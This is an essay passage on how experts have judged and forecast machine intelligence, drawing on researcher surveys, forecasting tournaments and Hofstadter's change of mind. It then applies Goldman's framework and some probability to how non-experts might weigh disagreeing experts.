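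Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) came closer to asking about intelligence in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. They reported answers from 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues within three years, about 5 percent of those who qualified. They asked respondents to agree or disagree that "some generative model trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of those who took a side, 51 percent agreed, rising to 67 percent when the model could also learn from images or other data. They deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt, so some of the disagreement is probably about what the word means.

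The even split also depends on who answered. Among Americans 61 percent agreed, but among Europeans only 31 percent did. Americans made up 58 percent of the sample and 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association. For the total to come to 51 percent, everyone outside the United States must have averaged about 37 percent. If the sample had matched the membership, agreement would have been roughly

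0.35 × 61 + 0.65 × 37 ≈ 45 percent

and the headline would have been that most language researchers doubted it. Men were also more likely to agree than women, by 58 percent to 37.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what their peers thought. On average they guessed that 47 percent would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Researchers who judge expert opinion from conferences and social media can evidently get it badly wrong, even in their own field.

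Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about every *occupation* instead, respondents put the 50 percent point at 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys, as well as the fact that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object more broadly that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are.

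A survey published in March 2026 has 4,260 responses from AI researchers, and the team that ran it believes it is the largest of its kind so far. The responses were collected in June and July 2024, so they were old by the time they were published, and only about 4 percent of the people invited are in the final data. Asked what one thing worried them most about AI, 5 percent named the public's misunderstanding of it, and another 5 percent named hype. One researcher worried that people fail to recognise that current AI is "not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". Because the question was open-ended, the answers don't show how many others share that worry.

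None of these surveys sampled enough philosophers, psychologists or animal behaviour researchers to compare them with AI researchers. Their main results are about future machines, methods and worries, so they don't show how many experts think an existing machine is intelligent.

### Where experts stood in 2026

Interviews from the second half of 2026 are more direct, though editors choose whom to interview. In September the magazine Undark asked five experts, too few to be a representative sample, whether AI could ever match human intelligence. According to *What Does the 'I' in AI Really Mean?* (Downes, 2026), they mostly held that the two are fundamentally different. The linguist Emily Bender said the difference lies in how people attach meaning to words. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, suspects that the experts can't say how people do this, and he thinks human and machine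 intelligence are fundamentally the same.

Bender has a separate objection to the question itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, choose chess moves, match photographs of faces and generate text, and she regards lumping them together as part of a marketing pitch. This is a good reason not to ask whether "AI" is intelligent, but we can still ask whether a particular model is.

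In the same month as the Undark interviews, Gebru and Bender argued in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the mathematical breakthroughs companies had announced over the summer were less novel than they looked. Readers who took the article as a guide to what machines could do in mathematics would soon have been surprised by the proofs that followed in October and November, though those proofs can't refute a claim about the summer.

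Melanie Mitchell's position is more open to evidence. In March, she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that language models did not yet have the models of the world they would need to deal with novelty. Experiments could show that she is wrong about this, and the word "yet" allows for that. She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. In August, she told the hosts of Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it.

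In UVM Magazine's *How Smart is AI?*, published in November, Chris Danforth says that AI doesn't know anything and adds, "I don't think AI can be smart because it can't feel." No experiment on performance could change his mind, because his condition for intelligence is feeling. Geoffrey Jefferson set much the same condition in 1949. Danforth, a mathematician at the University of Vermont, uses machine learning to look for signs of depression and praises its ability to find patterns, so his view probably doesn't come from ignorance of what these systems can do.

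Some enthusiasts make concessions too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting text well requires understanding the world, and that the models have acquired this understanding. But in late 2025 he said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", as Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review. Sutskever now runs a rival company, which might benefit if investors believed that existing methods were fundamentally flawed.

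*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that LLMs have a good deal of functional understanding in limited areas, shown by systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning, but lack the body, stable inner state and ability to go on learning that human-like understanding would need. It rejects both "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything". An expert will sound like an enthusiast or a sceptic depending on whether they emphasise the models' abilities or what they lack.

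### Forecasts that were too hopeful

In a lecture in November 1957, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the following ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics found to have considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

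None of these predictions had come true by 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so the chess prediction came true thirty years late. When the theorem prediction came true depends on which theorems count as important. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but many mathematicians had never heard of it. The theorems that programs proved in 2026 are widely known among mathematicians. Psychologists did come to use computer models widely, though most of their theories still aren't programs.

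Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978.

Simon and Newell had obvious career reasons for optimism, but they also had evidence. In 1956 their Logic Theorist program had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the logical foundations of mathematics. The field had gone from nothing to proving theorems in about two years, so ten years may well have seemed enough for chess. They couldn't have known that the next steps would be so much harder. They also said in the lecture that machines that think, learn and create already existed. They were therefore generous in judging existing machines as well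 as in forecasting, but only their forecasts had dates by which they could be checked.

Some experts were still too optimistic long after the 1960s. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists well after those five years had passed. Hinton later said that he had meant only reading images and had been wrong about the timing. In her talks, Mitchell collects examples of overconfidence among AI experts. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agrees with her that AI researchers may not be the right people to ask for predictions.

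### Forecasts that were too doubtful

Since 2021, the best-documented errors have instead been underestimates of progress. That year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind for several standard tests of AI. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9 percent of them. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and just over 50 percent by 2025. On the last day of June 2022, Google announced a model that scored 50.3 percent, reaching the level forecast for 2025 three years early. Most of the forecasters were not AI experts, but Steinhardt was, and he had been surprised that their forecasts were so high.

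A larger exercise compared experts on subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of their forecasts could be scored. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, also from the institute, reports that the two groups did equally well overall but that both had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so.

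The clearest example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median expert expected a machine to win a gold medal in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent.

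| What people forecast | When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, school competition problems, by mid-2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, by mid-2022 | 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal, experts | 2022 | 2030 | 2025 |
| Olympiad gold medal, superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | 2025 |
| Cybench, computer security tasks, by end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
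| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer, by end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics, by end of 2025 | around the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides the figures for 2025. The forecasts in every row of the table underestimated progress, although the last did so only barely. If the rows were independent, the chance of all seven being underestimates would be 1 in 128. But they aren't independent, because the two olympiad rows concern the same event, and the advances that raised one score generally helped with the others.

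A similar calculation is possible with probabilities. The superforecasters had given chances of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent to the scores that models went on to reach on MATH, MMLU and a test of reading comprehension, and 2.3 percent to the olympiad result. Multiplied together, these give about 1 in 32,000. The experts' figures for the same four results were 21.4, 25, 43.5 and 8.6 percent, which multiply to about 1 in 500. Again, the real odds were much less extreme, because the results are linked, and if machines can win olympiads they will also do well on MATH. Still, a forecaster who had allowed properly for a general acceleration would have given each result a higher chance.

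Expert opinion became more divided as progress continued. In a 2025 panel, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at around 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30 percent or lower, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. These are seven famous problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. AI settled the matter in 2026, fourteen years before the deadline. One standard way to score such a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens:

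(1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04  and  (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better, so the hopeful quarter did much better on this question. A single event can't show that they are better forecasters in general, because someone who gives everything a high probability will also score well whenever the event happens.

### Pride, caution or speed

If experts prized human thought too highly to imagine a machine matching it, we would expect underestimates like these. Mathematics is among the abilities that intellectuals prize most, and the forecasts for MATH in 2022 were the least accurate. Steinhardt's forecasters were a little too hopeful about machines recognising pictures subtly altered to fool them, an ability few people are proud of having.

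Pride explains the later results less well. Around the start of 2025, forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, the hardest mathematics on the list, but missed by 20 points on computer security. If pride had been lowering their estimates, they should have been furthest off on mathematics. Forecasts have also improved since 2021, which suggests that people had been assuming an outdated rate of progress and then corrected it, although different people made the two sets of forecasts.

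Ordinary caution can explain much of why superforecasters underestimated the machines. They tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, and for most of AI's history a forecast of slow progress would have been more likely to be right. This approach works well on most questions but badly when a field suddenly speeds up. Superforecasters also had less at stake in the question than AI experts, and they underestimated the machines more.

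People who expected AI to become extremely powerful made the same mistake. In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who are known for warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic, publicly estimated the chance that a machine would win olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano said 8 percent, and Yudkowsky said at least 16. Neither had any evident wish to defend the idea that humans are special, yet Christiano's estimate was almost the same as that of the tournament's experts, so people can arrive at such a low estimate without being proud of human thought.

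None of this rules out pride in particular people, because the forecasting exercises were not designed to measure how much anyone values human thought.

Even a proven bias in someone's forecasts would not show that their concept of intelligence is biased. A forecaster who expected 12.7 percent on MATH may have been willing to call a machine intelligent if it scored 50. Danforth could predict every score correctly and still deny that the machine is intelligent, because he thinks intelligence requires feeling. The same person can even make the two kinds of error in opposite directions, as a biologist would who calls flatworms intelligent but thinks machines will never do mathematics.

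### Hofstadter's change of mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue refuted this in 1997 by beating Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Hofstadter had already given up the assumption behind his prediction in 1996, after Kasparov lost a single game to the machine. Hofstadter said then that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

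That revision went against the machine, as we would expect if pride biases experts. Hofstadter has given unusually direct evidence of the motive that Turing attributed to intellectuals. In the 1990s, a program by the composer David Cope shook him by writing imitations of Chopin good enough to deceive trained musicians. Mitchell, his former student, quotes him in her 2019 book on AI as saying that if a small chip could trivialise minds as deep as Chopin's, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about".

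In June 2022 Hofstadter still dismissed language models. He and a colleague had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and it had given a date. He wrote in The Economist that the model had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. About a year later, after the release of GPT-4, he told an interviewer that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought machines could in principle rival human intelligence, but had assumed this was too far off to worry about. Now he expected them to surpass people soon, and this terrified him.

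Hofstadter had strong reasons to resist this conclusion, so wishful thinking can't easily explain why he reached it. His change of mind also shows that an expert who admits to prizing human thought can still respond to evidence. But fear can distort a judgement as much as hope can, and someone who has just been badly wrong in one direction may overcorrect. Journalists are also more likely to report that a famous sceptic has changed his mind than that another sceptic hasn't, so his case is weak evidence of how often experts do so.

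Hofstadter still criticized some of what the machines produced. In July 2023 he published an essay in The Atlantic about a passage in which GPT-4, writing in his voice, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought the passage sounded nothing like him and got the reasons wrong.

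## How a non-expert should weigh what experts say

Most people who read that Hofstadter is terrified of machines, and that Danforth thinks they can't be smart, have no way of checking either man's reasoning. They have to decide whom to believe, and how much. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the "novice/2-expert" problem. His novice either has no opinion on the subject, or has one but doesn't trust it enough to use it in choosing between experts. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other is in a similar position. The juror didn't see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

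Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records. All five help less with machine intelligence than with, say, medicine.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A novice usually can't tell whether the technical statements in an expert's argument are true, or how well they support the conclusion, but can see how experts respond to each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first knows more. In the dispute over Apple's puzzle study, for example, a reader with no training could see that Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river crossings after critics objected, so the critics had evidently caught a real mistake. The reader could also see that the researchers had an answer to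 the other main criticism, about long outputs, which the study had evidently withstood.

Many expert statements come without a debate, though. Downes complained that the five experts in Undark gave no insight into what makes human and machine intelligence different. Experts can't reply to such a complaint in a short interview, so their silence is only weak evidence against them. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because practised debaters and coached witnesses can give them too. Language models have made fluency an even worse guide; for example, the best-known reply to the Apple study was mostly the work of Claude Opus.

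Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered methods and facts they themselves accept. If a field is mistaken, its graduates learn the same mistakes. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. No degree certifies that someone can tell whether a machine is intelligent. A doctorate in machine learning is evidence that its holder can build a system, and one in developmental psychology that its holder can design a fair test for a child.

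An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman thinks a novice with nothing else to go on is right to trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one. His example is a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to sponsor studies of more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. In the debate about machine intelligence, it is hard to find an expert with no stake. Financial interests can be traced, but experts don't have to disclose pride in human thought. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder to notice, because the colleagues a novice might consult have it too.

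Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answers may still be able to judge past ones, because a question can become easier to answer with time. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Forecasts about machines work the same way. Estimating in 2022 when a machine would win olympiad gold took some expertise, but in 2025 anyone could read that two had reached the standard.

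Kelly notes in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that track records are far easier to get in some fields than in others. In AI, this also varies between questions within the field. An expert can have an excellent record of predicting test scores but none of judging whether the machines that earn them are intelligent, because there is no particular date on which it will become obvious whether a machine understands what it is doing. Goldman adds that a correct answer is more impressive when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then less likely. A forecaster who predicted a score of 40 percent on a test where models later reached 40.7 therefore deserves more credit than one who correctly answered a yes-or-no question.

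### Why agreement can mislead

Goldman spends much of his paper on why counting experts, seemingly the simplest method, can fail. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

Probability shows why. How far expert X's "yes" should move a novice depends on the ratio

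P(X says yes | yes is true) / P(X says yes | yes is false)

If X is right 80 percent of the time either way, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A novice who began at even odds should now think "yes" 80 percent likely. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds by

P(Y says yes | X says yes, yes is true) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, yes is false)

If Y worked independently and is as good as X, the ratio is 4 again, and the probability rises to 94 percent. If Y always follows X, both parts of the ratio are 1, so the probability stays at 80 percent. It also stays there if Y repeats only 40 percent of X's opinions but is as likely to repeat a wrong one as a right one, because the ratio is then 0.4/0.4. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

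A minority of experts can outweigh a majority whose members all rely on the same source. Suppose ten experts all take their "yes" from one source that is right 80 percent of the time, and three experts, each as reliable as that source, reach "no" independently. The ten count as one piece of evidence, which favors "yes" by 4 to 1. The three count separately, and together they favor "no" by 4³, or 64, to 1. A novice who started at even odds should think the majority is wrong, at odds of 16 to 1.

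Real experts are rarely gurus' followers and rarely independent. They read the same papers, use the same tests and learn from the same teachers, so their errors tend to go together. If ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, the average of n experts is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand experts would still carry the weight of slightly less than two, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits and found them remarkably low. Nobody has measured the correlation among experts on machine intelligence, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but it would not have to be very high for most of a long list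 of signatures to be redundant.

Averaging experts' predictions does not remove a bias they all share. If each expert predicts a model's score on a future test with a typical random error of 10 points, and all of them also guess 8 points too low because they rely on the same outdated assumption, averaging reduces the random error but leaves the 8-point bias.

| | Typical random error | Shared bias |
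|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10 points | 8 points |
| Average of ten, independent random errors | 3.2 points | 8 points |
| Average of ten, random errors correlated at 0.5 | 7.4 points | 8 points |

In the second row, averaging has removed most of the random error, so the result would look precise but still be about 8 points too low. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) has a similar example with twelve evaluators whose training is so alike that their biases correlate at 0.9. Combining their judgements reduces the random noise to 29 percent of one evaluator's, but removes only about as much bias as 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel becomes more confident while staying almost as biased as any one member.

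Correlation does less harm to a majority vote on a yes-or-no question if the influences voters share never make the group more likely to be wrong than right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, under this condition, the majority of a large enough group will get the answer right. Otherwise, some risk of error remains however many people vote. A leaked test is an influence that makes the group more likely to be wrong than right. Everyone who judged GPT-4's programming by problems already in its training data would have overrated it, and adding more judges would not have helped.

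### Whether a copied opinion counts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but thinks Goldman's principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing "is not in general true". His main example, as Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast. They may be good at judging meteorologists even if they are bad at meteorology. If they chose whom to follow by looking at past forecasts, their choice is evidence that this meteorologist is reliable. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

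The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* presents her argument through a logic exam. A cheat looks at the answers of three equally good students and sees that Beth and Chad agree and Anna disagrees, but has also seen Chad copy from Beth. Lackey thinks Chad's agreement adds some support for Beth's answer if he first checked it, or had satisfied himself that she was good at logic. She agrees that it adds nothing if he copied blindly, but says this is because Chad was irrational and so is no longer Beth's equal as a thinker. She sees no need for a general principle about dependence.

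Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the way the bird struts. Each method is right 90 percent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, although nobody copied anyone or reasoned badly. Barnett argues that the value of agreement depends on whether the onlooker could have predicted it. Once one of the millions has spoken, the rest are certain to say the same. The same reasoning applies to the better version of Chad, whose agreement helps only if there was some chance that he would distrust Beth or correct her. If the cheat already knows that Chad trusts her, his agreement adds no evidence.

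Barnett's test seems the most useful for a non-expert because it requires only some familiarity with what experts usually say, not knowledge of how they formed their opinions. A hundred commentators who rely on the Apple study are rather like the people watching the strut. A long-standing critic who calls the latest model a text predictor, or an investor who calls it a milestone, has said what anyone would have expected. Coady's point still helps in deciding whom to ask. Computer scientists who defer to Terence Tao on whether a proof contains new ideas add little to what he says about the proof, but they tell outsiders that he is the right person to consult.

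### How laypeople respond to expert views

In at least one set of experiments, people readily accepted experts' views and drew conclusions that went beyond what the experts had said. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, gave each of 331 people in the United Kingdom one of two descriptions of what experts think about AI. In the optimistic version, experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, perhaps soon. In the pessimistic version, experts thought this could not happen in the near future and called the apparent intelligence of chatbots an illusion.

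Readers of the optimistic version gave an average rating of 6.13 on a scale from 1 to 7 for how intelligent AI would be in the near future, while readers of the pessimistic version gave 4.21. The difference was 1.47 standard deviations, more than ten times the effect of an AI label on the slogans in Nikolova and colleagues' study. On a scale where 0 meant equal to a human, the optimistic group put AI clearly above humans (1.78 out of 3) and the pessimistic group put it somewhat below (−0.78). People who thought they knew a lot about AI were swayed about as much as everyone else.

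The comparison is limited because both versions contained reasons and examples as well as opinions, and both wrongly described the experts as largely in agreement. The experiment had no third group that read neither version, so it can't show which version changed people's views more. Some participants may simply have repeated what they had just read.

Neither description discussed whether AI would behave morally, yet readers of the optimistic one expected it to be more moral, by 0.48 standard deviations. They also trusted it more and considered it more dangerous. In a second experiment, 374 people read that independent experts had tested a fictional system, OmegaAI, on vaccine research and been either highly impressed or highly unimpressed. The favourable report again raised ratings of OmegaAI's morality, and it raised trust by 1.13 standard deviations. Someone who hears that experts consider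 a machine intelligent may therefore form beliefs about its character that the experts gave no evidence for.

### A procedure, applied to one expert's statement

A non-expert can guard against bias in an expert's statement by judging its parts separately. Claims about what a machine can do and how it does it deserve the most deference, provided they come from the relevant field. Calling the machine "intelligent" deserves the least, because it is partly a value judgement. *What do experts know* makes the general point that experts' opinions often contain elements from outside their domain, such as values.

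Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in August 2026 that researchers still have no good way of measuring how machines think, and that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms.

The part about measurement concerns how well anyone knows what machines can do. Mathematicians are the people to ask about proofs, software engineers about code, and psychologists about tests of reasoning and understanding. Mitchell is a computer scientist, but she borrows her methods from research on babies and animals. One of these is to vary a test to expose shortcuts, as she and Martha Lewis did in their shuffled-alphabet experiments. A non-expert should give considerable weight to her view on whether the usual tests are good enough. Her criticism doesn't apply to a proof that Lean has checked, because that result doesn't depend on a psychological test.

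When Mitchell mentions non-human mechanisms, she is making a claim about process. The best authorities on this are researchers who look inside networks and cognitive scientists, who know how people do the same tasks. Neel Nanda's small network, which added numbers by rotating them around a clock face, is a clear example of what Mitchell means. But she also says that the methods for studying machine cognition are inadequate, and if they are, the evidence that it is non-human must be limited too. Engineers know that a language model and a brain are built and trained differently, but this leaves open how much their reasoning differs. A non-expert should be less confident in this part of her statement than in the first.

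Quanta Magazine applies the phrase "alien intelligence" to babies and animals as well as machines, which suggests that Mitchell is recommending a way of studying machines more than judging them. One newspaper could report the phrase as an admission that machines are intelligent, and another as a denial that their intelligence is real. People don't have to use the word "intelligence" as Mitchell or either newspaper does, as long as they make clear which sense they mean.

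The date of an expert's statement matters a great deal in this field. The interview, published on 20 August, covers recent breakthroughs in mathematics but predates the October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anything it implies about the limits of machines in mathematics needs checking against those. The claim about mechanisms has aged less, since outsiders have mostly seen finished proofs. With older statements, it helps to find out which model the expert had in mind, because a paper published this year may describe two-year-old systems.

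It also helps to ask what result would change the expert's mind. Mitchell proposes six principles for better assessing machine cognition, so she evidently thinks the problem can be solved. If tests built on such principles reliably predicted how models would do on unfamiliar tasks, it would be hard to keep calling the methods inadequate. Evidence that a model solves problems by the same steps as people, and goes wrong in the same places when the problems change, would count against the claim about mechanisms. If no result could count against a statement, it is probably about what a word means. This seems to be true of Danforth's remark that AI can't be "smart" because it can't feel.

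Finally, conclusions that go against the speaker's interest or inclination deserve extra weight. Suppose an enthusiast would call a new model a great advance 95 percent of the time if it were one, and 70 percent of the time if it weren't. The enthusiast's praise multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4. A sceptic who would praise a real advance only 30 percent of the time, and a false one 3 percent of the time, multiplies them by 10. Starting from even odds, the enthusiast's praise takes a non-expert to 58 percent and the sceptic's to 91. (The figures are invented, but the sceptic's praise will be stronger evidence whenever the sceptic is much less likely to give it by mistake.)

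Mitchell has criticised overconfidence about AI for years and works on better tests, so her conclusion suits her and doesn't earn the extra weight given to a claim that goes against the speaker's interests. It gets some support from METR, which exists to measure AI abilities and whose staff reported in November that this was becoming harder. They learned this largely by running models on long software tasks, whereas Mitchell draws on experimental psychology, so the agreement is at least partly independent. A claim that seems to go against the speaker's interests can still serve them, and Ilya Sutskever's remark that models generalise much worse than people may be an example.

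### Bias as an excuse for ignoring experts

Dismissing all experts as biased and judging for oneself would usually make things worse. Bias is a reason to discount what an expert says, but it isn't evidence for the opposite view. Non-experts have the same biases. They may be proud of human thought, many worry about their jobs, and some have grown fond of a chatbot. Most of the evidence that people rate work lower when it is labelled as AI-made comes from studies of the public.

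Suppose an expert and a non-expert estimate a machine's score on a test, and both guess 10 points too low out of the same pride. The expert's random errors are typically 10 points and the non-expert's 25. The usual way to combine a bias with random error is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

expert: √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

non-expert: √(10² + 25²) ≈ 27 points

A non-expert who dismisses the expert's opinion removes none of the bias and nearly doubles the typical error. The expert's opinion is the worse choice only if the expert's bias outweighs their greater knowledge. This can happen with a paid spokesperson, but anyone who alleges such a bias needs to show it in each case.

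People are also bad at noticing their own biases. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the "bias blind spot". In their surveys, people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their seminar classmates or fellow travellers at an airport. Any one of them might have been right, but most people can't be less biased than the typical person. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average read how the tendency to overrate oneself could have affected their answers, and most still insisted that their ratings were objective.

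Intelligence doesn't seem to reduce the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich reported in 2012 that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot, and that people without one were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. Experts and the people who accuse them of bias are therefore unlikely to discover their own pride or wishful thinking by looking inward.

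A non-expert can apply the same standard to both sides. Anyone who dismisses Google's researchers because they have a product to sell should also ask what a professional sceptic would lose by changing his mind. It is a bad sign if the experts a reader considers biased are exactly the ones whose conclusions the reader dislikes. It helps to decide how much weight a study deserves from its methods alone, before reading the results.

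### Suspending judgement when experts split

A simpler policy is to form no opinion when experts disagree. A philosophical theory called the equal weight view supports this policy. Suppose two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it, but one concludes "yes" and the other "no". According to the theory, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, which leaves both undecided. Kelly argues against the theory because he thinks the original evidence still counts, so a person who judged it correctly need not become completely undecided. But this doesn't help a novice, who can't tell which of the two judged it correctly.

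Some philosophers doubt that novices can do any better by assessing the experts. *No Trespassing!* argues that looking for signs of reliability won't dependably lead people from doubt to a better justified opinion, and that trying to settle the issue oneself is even less promising. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise holds that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree. Suspending judgement also leaves less room for a novice's own wishes, which could otherwise influence every decision about whom to trust.

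As a general rule, though, it gives too much power to dissenters. Almost any conclusion has a qualified opponent somewhere, and a company or campaign can usually find one. Goldman compares creationists with evolutionary scientists, and he doesn't think a novice would have to side with the creationists even if they outnumbered the scientists. Several separate programs have checked the Riemann proof, so an expert who rejected it without finding a faulty line should hardly change anyone's mind.

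The rule of suspending judgement when experts disagree also assumes that they are answering the same question. In the 2022 survey, language researchers split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could understand language. But each used their own definition of "understand", so two of them could have given opposite answers while agreeing on every fact about the model. Similarly, Gary Marcus and Scott Aaronson disagree sharply about where AI is heading, yet both were amazed by the Riemann proof. A non-expert who concluded from their disagreement that nobody knows what Claude can do would be ignoring something they agree on.

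It makes sense for a non-expert to suspend judgement on only some parts of the question. Specialists disagree about how a large model reaches its answers and have little direct evidence, and a non-expert has no good way of choosing between them. Doubt is the right response, though a non-expert can still lean towards one view. What the model can do in mathematics or programming has often been checked, and where it has, doubt would be a mistake. A non-expert who knows the facts can decide whether to call the model "intelligent" by picking a sense of the word and stating it.

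Suspended judgement is also easy to confuse with denial. Someone who says the experts disagree, and then treats the machine as unintelligent, has taken a side. Many practical decisions don't have to wait for the experts to agree. A school that is considering letting a model mark essays can try it on a few hundred that teachers have already marked and see where the marks differ.
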